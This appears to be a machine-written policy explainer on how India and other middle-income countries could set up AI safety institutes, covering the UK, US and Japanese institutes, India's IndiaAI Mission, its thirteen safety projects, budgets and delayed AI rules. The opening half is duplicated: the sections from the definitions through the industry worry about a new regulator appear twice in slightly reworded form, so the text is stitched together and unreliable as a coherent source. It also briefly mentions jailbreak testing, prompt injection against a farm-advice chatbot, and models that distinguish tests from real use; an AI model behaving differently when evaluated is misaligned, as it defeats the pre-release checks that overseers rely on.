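# How India and other middle-income countries can build AI safety institutes and a role in AI standards

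## What is an AI safety institute, and why would a country without frontier models want one?

An AI safety institute is a public technical body that tests advanced AI systems and develops methods for testing them, usually without power to regulate. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. About ten governments, nearly all in rich countries, now run such a body. Some use "security" or "standards" in its name instead of "safety".

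India, Kenya and Brazil are middle-income countries, meaning that the World Bank places them in its lower-middle or upper-middle income group. In AI policy they also count as "smaller" countries because they have less AI capacity, meaning leading laboratories, computing power and specialist staff. This includes India, even though it has the largest population in the world.

The institutes mostly test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. It can be open-ended, as when a security specialist spends a week trying to get a model to help with a break-in. A benchmark is a narrower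 test with a fixed set of items and a scoring rule. For example, a thousand medical questions in Hindi with an answer key would let a buyer compare two systems on the same test. A technical standard is a published, agreed specification or procedure. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### What the first institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the fullest early description of these bodies, compares the institutes of the UK, the US and Japan. All three are part of government and depend on technical experts, and the UK and US institutes hired some well-known AI researchers. They work only on the safety of advanced AI and leave the rest of AI policy to other departments. None of them can regulate. The European Union's AI Office does similar testing work, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act.

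AI safety institutes do research, contribute to standards and cooperate with each other, and evaluation is central to all three. In its early tests, the UK institute checked whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, or carry out long sequences of actions on their own. It also checked whether users could use prompts to bypass the models' safeguards (a "jailbreak"). A test that works well in research can later become an agreed procedure and contribute to standards. Governments that run the same test can also compare results, which gives them something specific to cooperate on. The institutes rarely issue standards themselves. They draft methods and guidelines, which organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) take through the slower process of formal agreement.

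Of the three institutes, only the UK's had published substantial evaluation work when Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024. Japan had said that its institute would not do its own research and development and would draw on its partners' work. Japan's approach is a useful precedent for a country with few specialists, since it means an institute can start by competently interpreting and using other people's tests.

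Both of the original institutes have since changed their names and emphasis. The UK's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The science and technology ministry called the change a "reset" (DSIT, 2025), and the minister explained it by the institute's focus on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with more attention to commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following a September 2026 executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page.

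### What an importing country would use one for

Suppose a company offers an Indian state government a speech-recognition service for its benefits helpline and quotes an excellent benchmark score. The score may be accurate but still be a poor guide to how well the service will work for the helpline's callers, because the test used other speakers. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found three academic audits of commercial face and speech services in India, all of which reported that performance held up on Western benchmarks but fell sharply on Indian faces and voices. It adds that comparable test sets for most African languages are limited or missing. The Indian audits date from 2021 and 2022, and the services have presumably changed since, but nobody has a standing duty to repeat the audits, which is a fair argument for a permanent tester.

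Regulators need the same skill. A health ministry or a financial supervisor has to decide whether a vendor's evidence is good enough, but it rarely employs anyone who has tested a model. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, reports that one of the main arguments among Indian supporters of an institute is that government does not necessarily have the expertise to test and assess AI systems. One technical body that several regulators can consult is cheaper than a team in each.

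An institute can also help investigate AI systems after something goes wrong. In Buenos Aires, a civil-society lawsuit led a court to order technical examinations of a facial recognition system that the city could lawfully use only to find listed fugitives. The examiners found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and in 2022 a judge declared the system unconstitutional. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that matches people's records across government databases, but it was refused access and had to publish its method and human rights findings instead. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe both cases, which show that an investigator needs technical staff and a right of access. An institute supplies the staff, but the right of access has to come from a law, a court or a minister.

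The last use is diplomatic. The Indian supporters whom Chaudhuri interviewed wanted an institute partly to keep richer states from settling global norms among themselves, and some experts expected the new network of institutes to shape worldwide standards. They had reason to think so, since the US standards agency, NIST, houses a centre with related aims. Its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists tasks that include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring US dominance of international standards. A government that wants to set conditions on imported models will be negotiating with officials assigned those tasks, and it will do better if it has its own test results.

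The cheapest alternative is to have no institute and read what the Americans and British publish. Much of that work is good, and a newcomer should certainly use it. But the US centre has repeatedly assessed Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. These are obvious candidates for a government that wants a capable model on its own machines, and an assessor charged with securing American dominance is not a neutral adviser on whether to pick one. There is also no guarantee that the centre will keep publishing results. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another version of the story, added that officials there had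 been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre does not seem to have stopped publishing entirely, since NIST lists its draft on evaluation practice as open for comment until February 2027.

### The fear of another regulator

Chaudhuri reports that Indian industry's main worry is that an institute would become one more office to deal with. Many Indian ministries already have their own views on AI regulation, and companies expected administrative overreach to spoil a new idea. Some of the people he spoke to also wondered whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. His essay is based on conversations, and he describes it as "loose thoughts", so it is evidence that the worry exists but doesn't show how common it is.

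Chaudhuri attributes much of the scepticism to a belief that existing institutes are essentially rule-making bodies. Araujo and colleagues show that this is wrong for the UK, US and Japanese institutes. A government can copy their design and leave rules to the ministries that already write them. This answers most of the objection, but I don't think it answers all of it if the institute also works on standards, because a voluntary standard becomes compulsory once a law or a procurement contract cites it.

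## What is an AI safety institute, and why would a country without frontier models want one?

An AI safety institute is a public technical body that tests advanced AI systems and develops methods for testing them, usually without power to regulate. The UK and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. About ten governments, nearly all of them in rich countries, now run such a body, though some use "security" or "standards" in its name instead of "safety".

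India, Kenya and Brazil are middle-income countries, meaning that the World Bank places them in its lower-middle or upper-middle income group. They are also "smaller" countries when measured by AI capacity, which includes leading laboratories, computing power and specialist staff. Even India, the world's most populous country, is small by this measure.

The institutes mostly test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do or how it behaves. It can be open-ended, as when a security specialist spends a week trying to get a model to help with a break-in. A benchmark is a narrower test with a fixed set of items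 and a scoring rule, such as a thousand medical questions in Hindi with an answer key. Buyers can use it to compare two systems. A technical standard is a published, agreed specification or procedure that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### What the first institutes do

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the institutes of the UK, the US and Japan. All three are government bodies that depend on technical experts, and the UK and US institutes hired some well-known AI researchers. They focus on the safety of advanced AI and leave the rest of AI policy to other departments. None of them can regulate, unlike the European Union's AI Office, which does similar testing but also enforces the EU's AI Act.

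AI safety institutes work on research, standards and cooperation, and evaluation is central to that work. In its early tests, the UK institute checked whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be misused, or carry out sequences of actions on their own. It also checked whether users could get around the models' safeguards (a "jailbreak"). A test that works well in research can later become an agreed procedure and contribute to standards. Governments that run the same test can also compare results, which gives them something specific to cooperate on. The institutes seldom issue formal standards themselves, but they draft methods and guidelines that organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can then take through the slower process of formal agreement.

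The three institutes did very different amounts of evaluation work. When Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, only the UK's had published substantial evaluations. Japan had said its institute would do no research and development and would use its partners' work instead. That is a useful precedent for a country with few specialists, because its institute can start by using other people's tests competently.

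Both of the original institutes have since changed name and emphasis. The UK's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The science and technology ministry called the change a "reset" (DSIT, 2025), and the minister attributed it to the institute's focus on weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, with more attention to commercial potential, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page.

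### What an importing country would use one for

Suppose a company offers an Indian state government a speech-recognition service for its benefits helpline and quotes an excellent benchmark score. The score may be accurate and still tell the state very little, because the benchmark tested other speakers. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) identifies three academic audits of commercial face and speech services in India, all of which found that services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. The paper adds that comparable test sets for most African languages are limited or missing. The Indian audits date from 2021 and 2022, and the services have presumably changed since. Academics have no duty to repeat an audit every time a vendor updates its product, which is a fair argument for a permanent testing body.

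Regulators also need expertise in testing AI. A health ministry or financial supervisor has to decide whether a vendor's evidence is good enough, often with no one on staff who has tested a model. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, reports that some Indian supporters of an institute argue that government does not necessarily have the expertise to test and assess AI systems. Several regulators could consult one technical body, whereas separate teams would compete for the same few specialists.

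An AI safety institute can also help investigate systems after something goes wrong. In Buenos Aires, a civil-society lawsuit led to court-ordered technical examinations of a facial recognition system that the city could lawfully use only to find listed fugitives. The examiners found searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and a court ruled the system unconstitutional in 2022. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that matches people's records across government databases, but could not get access and published its method and human rights findings instead. These two cases, both described by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, show that an investigator needs a right of access as well as technical staff. An institute can supply the staff, but the right of access has to come from a law, a court or a minister.

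The last use is diplomatic. The Indian supporters in Chaudhuri's essay wanted an institute partly to keep richer states from settling global norms among themselves. Their concern was reasonable, because the US standards agency, NIST, houses a centre with the task of protecting American interests in this area. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists the centre's tasks, which include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring US dominance of international standards. A government that wants to set conditions on imported models will be negotiating with officials who have those tasks, and will be in a stronger position if it has its own test results.

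The cheapest alternative to building an institute is to read what the American and British ones publish. A newcomer should use that work, but the US centre is charged with securing American dominance, so it is not a neutral adviser on whether to choose a Chinese model. It has repeatedly assessed Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. These are obvious candidates for a government that wants a capable model on its own machines.

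Other countries also cannot count on the US centre for AI safety to keep publishing results. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), said that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Another version, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), raised concerns about the centre's independence because staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The centre does not seem to have stopped publishing entirely, since NIST lists its draft on evaluation practice as open for comment until February 2027.

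### The fear of another regulator

According to Chaudhuri, Indian industry's main worry is that an institute would become one more office to deal with. Many Indian ministries already have their own views on AI regulation, and companies expected administrative overreach to spoil a new idea. Some sceptics also wondered whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri draws on conversations and calls the essay a set of "loose thoughts", so it is evidence that the worry about bureaucracy exists, but it doesn't show how common that worry is.

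The UK, US and Japanese institutes are not essentially rule-making bodies, although Chaudhuri traces much of the scepticism to a belief that existing institutes are. A government can copy the design of these three and leave rules to the ministries that already write them. This answers most of the objection, but less of it if the institute also works on standards, because a voluntary standard becomes compulsory once a law or procurement contract requires it.

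An institute that reassures industry it will never have enforcement powers also gives up some of its leverage in negotiating access to models. Araujo and colleagues think that government status probably helped the first institutes negotiate access to leading models, since companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. India may be able to make a similar threat because it has so many potential users, but Kenya probably cannot.

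Instead of copying the West, Chaudhuri proposes a centre in a leading technology university or an incubator, with cheap computing power and laboratories for agriculture, water and health. It would be open to technologists from Kenya or Nauru as well as Germany and the United States. Such a centre would look much less like a regulator, but also less like a tester, and a body that helps to build systems has a reason to be lenient when it later assesses them.

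### The dispute over systems already in use

Galdon Clavell and Magaard raise a different objection: they think the institutes test the wrong things. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Yet the two could find fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, which they call the Global South. The new institutes monitor frontier models for biological and cyber risks or loss of control, so a program that ranks families for welfare falls outside their brief. Rich countries have the same gap, but they also have other layers of scrutiny, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue are absent in most of the Global South.

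Their most telling case is a child-welfare system in a Latin American country they do not name. It scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables and suggests alerts for the top 5 percent. Its makers reported a score of 0.94 on a common measure of ranking, which means that given one child whom the authorities later separated from the family and one whom they did not, the model ranks the first higher 94 percent of the time. This score does not measure how many of the separated children the system catches at the threshold where it raises an alert. The auditors found that it caught 73 percent.

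Separation is rare, at about 3 cases per 1,000 children. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, the system would flag about 195,000, of whom about 8,500 would later be separated, and would miss another 3,200 who would also be separated. The auditors also found that the developers had chosen separation as the target because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer serious harm without ever being separated. The model scored children aged 16 and 17, although its training data included nobody of that age. The auditors' organisation, Eticas, delivered the audit in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it have never released it.

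Eticas sells audits, so it benefits from demand for them, and its count covers only published work that its team could find. The paper also overstates its case against the institutes. It says they do no post-deployment monitoring, but the US centre's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for assessments after release, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, and NIST lists an agreement to support AI evaluation in federal procurement. The paper attributes the *International AI Safety Report* to the network of institutes, but the report came out of the Bletchley summit. It also describes the first edition as a document about frontier risks, although that edition covered bias and privacy too. Bengio and colleagues dropped those subjects from the 2026 edition, which gives the paper's argument some support.

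The main criticism still holds after these corrections, because checking a released model for national-security risks is very different from checking a ministry's welfare software. The UK chose this narrow focus deliberately. According to a government press release quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, the renamed institute will "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A middle-income country that copies the British mandate also adopts this narrow focus.

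Galdon Clavell and Magaard would spend the money on independent evaluation instead of a new institute. They argue that capacity follows funded demand, so development banks and foundations should make such evaluation, with guaranteed publication, a condition of their grants. That would probably produce more audits than a new agency could. But someone on the government's side still has to specify the tests and judge the results, especially when the state buys a system with its own money and no outside funder is involved.

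The risks from frontier models also reach countries that do not build them. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of attackers using AI in real cyber operations, and several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing before release has also become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. An importing country is therefore exposed to dangers that foreign tests may have missed. It is much less certain that its own small institute would catch them, and Araujo and colleagues expect diminishing returns as more institutes run the same general tests. They suggest that new institutes specialise in whatever suits their country.

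### Frontier risks, deployed systems, or both

An institute that studies frontier models shares a subject with its foreign counterparts and has a reason to join their discussions, but it depends on companies abroad for access. If it instead studies AI systems already used in public services, the government can order its own ministries to open their records, and the harms are already documented. The difficulty is then political, because the institute would be publishing its own employer's failures. The unreleased child-welfare audit shows how easily such a report can go unpublished.

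The two kinds of work overlap. Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed thirteen AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with the German development agency GIZ. One was a service that gives farming advice in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, using a language model that answers from retrieved documents. The project team had checked the answers carefully but had no structured defence against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text hijack the model, and no plan for AI-specific incidents. Finding that kind of weakness takes much the same skills as the UK institute's work on jailbreaks. The child-welfare audit instead needed statisticians with access to administrative records, and tests for biological misuse need a third kind of specialist.

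In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in India and the Global South to inclusion and institutional readiness. He also commends model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so he seems to want both kinds of work. A large institute could do all of this, but a small one needs to know whether to put a ministry's faulty system or a new frontier model first when the same few people are needed for both.

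## What has India built so far?

India has a funded research programme on AI safety, but as of October 2026 the government had not formally set up the institute it announced in January 2025. India has so far given priority to AI systems already in use over frontier models. Of the programme's thirteen selected projects, most deal with harms from systems in use, such as deepfakes and biased predictions, and none of the thirteen titles suggests tests for biological misuse or loss of control.

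### From a consultation to a call for partners

The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the Indian cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the Mission through a division called IndiaAI. Most of the Mission's money is for computing power, Indian-made models and start-ups. The institute belongs to the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, which gets a much smaller share and funds research on AI risks.

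Supporters were making the case for an institute by August 2024. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2024) noted that India had signed the Bletchley declaration and joined a ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul, and that both endorsed the idea of such institutes. The essay also predicted that companies would support one, because domestic testing capacity could help counter burdensome regulation and make it easier for Indian systems to work across markets.

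In 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's scope and operating model. That December, Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of parliament, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and how its members would be chosen. The minister of state, Jitin Prasada, gave a long written reply, published as MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). It covers the whole Mission, lists 27 planned training laboratories and mentions the consultation, but answers neither question.

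Vaishnaw, the technology minister, announced the institute at the end of January 2025, along with 18,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) and a call for proposals to build Indian foundation models. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would base its research on Indian datasets and fit it to the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity. Universities, research bodies and companies would do the work as "spokes" around a central hub.

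On 9 May 2025 IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners in the institute, and it later extended the deadline from 9 June to 9 July. The call for partners gives the institute four tasks:

- research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems
- India-specific frameworks, guidelines and protocols for AI governance
- training and awareness programmes
- preparation for the next generation of AI systems

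None of these tasks involves enforcement, so the call in effect answers O'Brien's first question. Yet it also makes the institute "responsible for ensuring" that organisations develop, deploy and adopt AI safely in India, which is a large responsibility for a body that can't give orders. The call doesn't mention testing particular models before or after release, which was the core of the British institute's early work. The fourth task could include such testing, but it is too vague to tell.

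### Guidelines, a summit and a group of ministries

The government published its national AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They set out principles that emphasize trust and putting people first, and create no new legal duties. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, described their philosophy as inclusive growth without stifling innovation, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that countries in the Global South need to close large gaps in capacity before they can participate meaningfully in AI governance.

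In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the latest in the series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park. A paper issued that month by the government's Press Information Bureau calls India's approach to AI "deployment-first", meaning that the priority is to get AI into farming, health care, education and public administration. The Summit also addressed advanced models. SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), an exam-preparation site's summary of a government release, lists frontier AI commitments and a guidance note among the Summit's results.

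The Guidelines also proposed a governance group and a committee of experts. In 2026 MeitY set up the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, an inter-ministerial body that coordinates AI policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators. This should help address the companies' complaint that ministries have separate views on AI rules, but the group will still need a source of technical advice.

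### How the hub and spoke works

India's hub is IndiaAI itself, which has so far issued separate calls for research projects and for institute partners. In a project call, IndiaAI publishes a list of themes and invites proposals from universities, research institutes, autonomous public bodies, start-ups and companies. It opened the second project call on 10 December 2024, with a deadline of 9 February 2025 (Press Information Bureau, *Opportunity for Indian Academic and R&D Institutes, Startups, Autonomous bodies & Companies*, 2024). IndiaAI received more than 400 proposals. A committee drawn from several kinds of organisation helped judge them, and the government announced five winners in October 2025.

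The partner call requires a longer commitment. Each partner would set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" inside its own organisation. The institute would give each cell work suited to its expertise, and that work could change as needs changed. Applicants must already have technical expertise and infrastructure. Many kinds of organisation are eligible, including trusts, government agencies and private companies. Each may submit only one proposal, though IndiaAI encourages joint ones.

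The government pays through grants-in-aid, which recipients spend on an agreed purpose and do not repay. It is less clear who owns the results, because the partner call refers applicants to separate terms and conditions for the grant. IndiaAI has said it wants to share the tools. In June 2025 Kavita Bhatia, then the Mission's chief operating officer, promised four tools for uses such as bias mitigation and risk evaluation, due between September and December that year. eGov's *India to roll out four responsible AI solutions on AIKosh this September* (2025) reported that these would go on AIKosh, the Mission's online platform, and that tools from the second call would be open source.

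This design suits a country whose AI researchers mostly work in universities and companies, since the hub doesn't have to recruit them into government jobs. It is also more spread out than the single centre that Chaudhuri proposed. But cell members would have other duties and employers, so the hub may struggle to assemble a team to test a new model if it appears during university exams, for example. A company that runs a cell may also sell AI systems, so the hub would need rules to stop it from helping to write tests for its own products.

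### The thirteen projects

IndiaAI selected the first eight projects in October 2024, according to News On Air's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024). Vaishnaw announced the institute three months later. The other five come from the second call, and the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) names their partners. In the table, IIT stands for Indian Institute of Technology, IIIT for one of the country's institutes of information technology, and TEC for the Telecommunication Engineering Center, the telecommunications department's technical and standards body.

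| Selected | Project | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Machine unlearning (making a trained model "forget" some of its data) | IIT Jodhpur |
| Oct 2024 | Synthetic data to reduce bias in datasets, and a framework for reducing bias in machine learning | IIT Roorkee |
| Oct 2024 | Reducing bias in health-care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| Oct 2024 | Explainable and privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune (a defence technology institute), Mindgraph Technology |
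| Oct 2024 | Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, TEC |
| Oct 2024 | Tools for assessing the fairness of AI models | IIIT Delhi, TEC |
| Oct 2024 | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits of algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| Oct 2024 | Track-LLM, on transparency and risk assessment for large language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, TEC |
| Oct 2025 | Saakshya, a deepfake detection framework | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras |
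| Oct 2025 | AI Vishleshak, for detecting audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's Directorate of Forensic Services |
| Oct 2025 | Real-time detection of voice deepfakes | IIT Kharagpur |
| Oct 2025 | Evaluating gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab, Karya |
| Oct 2025 | Anvil, a penetration-testing tool for language models and other generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad |

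Several of these projects could be useful outside India. The agriculture project aims to produce a public benchmark for detecting whether a farm advice service serves women worse than men, which is likely to be a problem in Kenya too. AI Vishleshak has a state forensic service as a partner, which would be an obvious user if the tool works. TEC is involved in three of the first eight projects, which gives those three a possible route into Indian standards.

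Anvil is the nearest to the British institute's work on safeguards, since penetration testing means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

The projects chosen in IndiaAI's second call cover fewer topics than the call did. IndiaAI asked for work on deepfakes, watermarking and labelling AI-generated content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and stress testing. Three of the five winning projects detect deepfakes, and none works on watermarking. This may reflect the quality of the proposals. Deepfake detectors need constant updating, since the people who make deepfakes can change their methods once a detector becomes common. If a grant ends when the tool is finished, nobody is left to update it, which is one reason to have a permanent institute to support the projects.

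### Whether the institute exists yet

Official descriptions of the institute's status conflict. IndiaAI said in its May 2025 call for partners that the institute "has been established". Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), another summary of the government's July 2026 release, also describes it as already set up. Two days after that summary's date, Prasada told the lower house of parliament that the institute "is being established", according to the news agency ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

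Sudeep Shrivastava, who had replaced Bhatia as chief operating officer, made the most recent statement on 7 October 2026, at a telecommunications conference in New Delhi. He counted thirteen projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. He said the Mission intended to add more after the "formal constitution" of the institute, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

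Prasada's and Shrivastava's statements are better evidence than an exam site's summary, and both came after IndiaAI's call. "Established" in 2025 most likely meant that the government had approved and named the plan. The thirteen projects are real, but they belong to the pillar, and the government could have funded them all without announcing an institute.

Leadership changes may have slowed progress. Abhishek Singh was the Mission's chief executive when Vaishnaw announced the institute. Saurabh Vijay, head of the authority that runs India's national identity system, took over in June 2026, according to webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Both of the Mission's senior posts changed hands between the announcement and Shrivastava's speech.

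### The money

The Mission's total allocation is ₹10,371.92 crore (one crore is ten million rupees) over five years, or about $1.2 billion at the exchange rate of December 2024. Another parliamentary answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), breaks this down by pillar. Computing power gets ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44 percent. Safe and Trusted AI gets ₹20.46 crore ($2.4 million), which is about 0.2 percent of the total and one-fifth of the amount set aside for overheads and contingencies.

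Neither this breakdown nor the partner call includes a budget figure for the institute. If the whole ₹20.46 crore went to the thirteen projects, each would receive an average of about ₹1.6 crore ($185,000), with nothing left for a central office. The government can add money or draw on other pillars. Some public summaries make the funding look much larger than it is. SuperKalam's assigns the entire ₹10,371 crore to Safe and Trusted AI, about 500 times the pillar's actual allocation.

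The Mission as a whole has also spent more slowly than planned. The government budgeted ₹551.75 crore for it in July 2024, according to Mint, but the think tank Takshashila puts actual spending for that financial year at ₹19.24 crore. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26, later cut that to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. Even if the Mission spends the full ₹800 crore and ₹1,000 crore, it will have used less than a fifth of its five-year allocation in three years.

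Takshashila finds that most of the money has gone to computing subsidies, chiefly for companies and consortia building Indian models, and that the other pillars have received little attention. The institute is therefore unlikely to have been delayed because the Mission lacks money. Raising the pillar's allocation to ₹100 crore would take less than 1 percent of the five-year total.

The computing subsidies could also help the institute. In October 2026 the Mission offered more than 38,000 GPUs through private suppliers, at an average price of nearly ₹115 per GPU-hour. At that price, a week on a machine with eight GPUs, which can run many open-weight models, costs about ₹155,000, or roughly a hundredth of the average project grant estimated above. A small Indian team could afford many tests on such models, and would probably find it harder to hire people to design them.

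### The delayed rules

India has no single AI law. The Information Technology Act of 2000 and the rules under it cover most AI services. For much of 2026 the government held that it did not yet need a law across all sectors, but its position changed over the summer and autumn. In July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, called for a "well-calibrated set of rules" with mandatory safeguards for AI platforms. In Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he notes that even the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, had begun to control access to some frontier models.

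On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for regulation. He wanted a "techno-legal" approach that combines law with technical measures, and he expected industry to carry out most of the regulation itself, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). The consultation paper would mainly cover safety and deepfakes, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

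The 30 days passed without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation and linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. The explanation is plausible because a paper mainly about deepfakes could look out of date if new models could weaken the encryption that protects bank accounts. But models will keep changing, and a ministry that waits for them to settle may never publish. An institute could advise MeitY on which developments affect the rules it is drafting.

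In his October speech, Vaishnaw also described a plan that would give an institute immediate work. The government intends to approve a list of start-ups and companies, and only those on the list could bid for AI projects in central and state government departments. Someone must decide which companies qualify and on what evidence. If approval depends only on a company's finances and paperwork, it will do little to stop the sale of a faulty welfare or speech-recognition system. The institute's cells could run the technical tests, provided that no cell tests its own organisation's products.

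### How urgent is an institute?

Two Hindustan Times opinion pieces argued for moving quickly. *The door is open* (18 September 2026) urged the government to use new legislation to set an example of inclusive AI governance for emerging economies. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (1 October 2026) warned that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and "India will inherit their answers".

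The second warning has some merit. India is not among the ten members of the International Network, the group of government institutes founded in November 2024, and Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that the country had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. India has also already lost something by waiting. In December 2024, Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Safety Institute* expressed hope that India would run the first such institute in the Global South and act as a bridge between richer and poorer countries, a role that requires a working institute.

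On 29 September, President Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact. Industry experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) advised India not to replicate the pact. They wanted India to have its own framework that fits its languages, scale and focus on applications, and that deals with deepfakes and cyber-attacks. They disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough.

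This position is compatible with having an institute, and the disagreement is about whether the framework or the institute should come first. Settling the framework first would give the institute a clear purpose and could give it a legal right to inspect systems. However, it would also delay the institute, because the framework depends on a consultation paper that is already late. A framework written without any testing experience may also contain requirements that nobody knows how to check.

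MeitY officials think India has less reason for alarm than the countries that build frontier models. In September, after public warnings from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reporters asked them whether India would slow its work on AI. The officials saw no reason to pause any research because "we are not at the frontier end of it." They also said India had always aimed for applications and models that work for its people. Business Standard reported the exchange in *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

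This is a reasonable answer to the question about a pause, since a pause on training frontier models would hardly affect a country that trains none. It is a much weaker argument for taking time over an institute, because an application can inherit the weaknesses of its underlying model, which may come from abroad. A focus on applications also creates more to test. Prasada told parliament in July that the Mission had identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, and thirteen research projects can assess at most a few of them.

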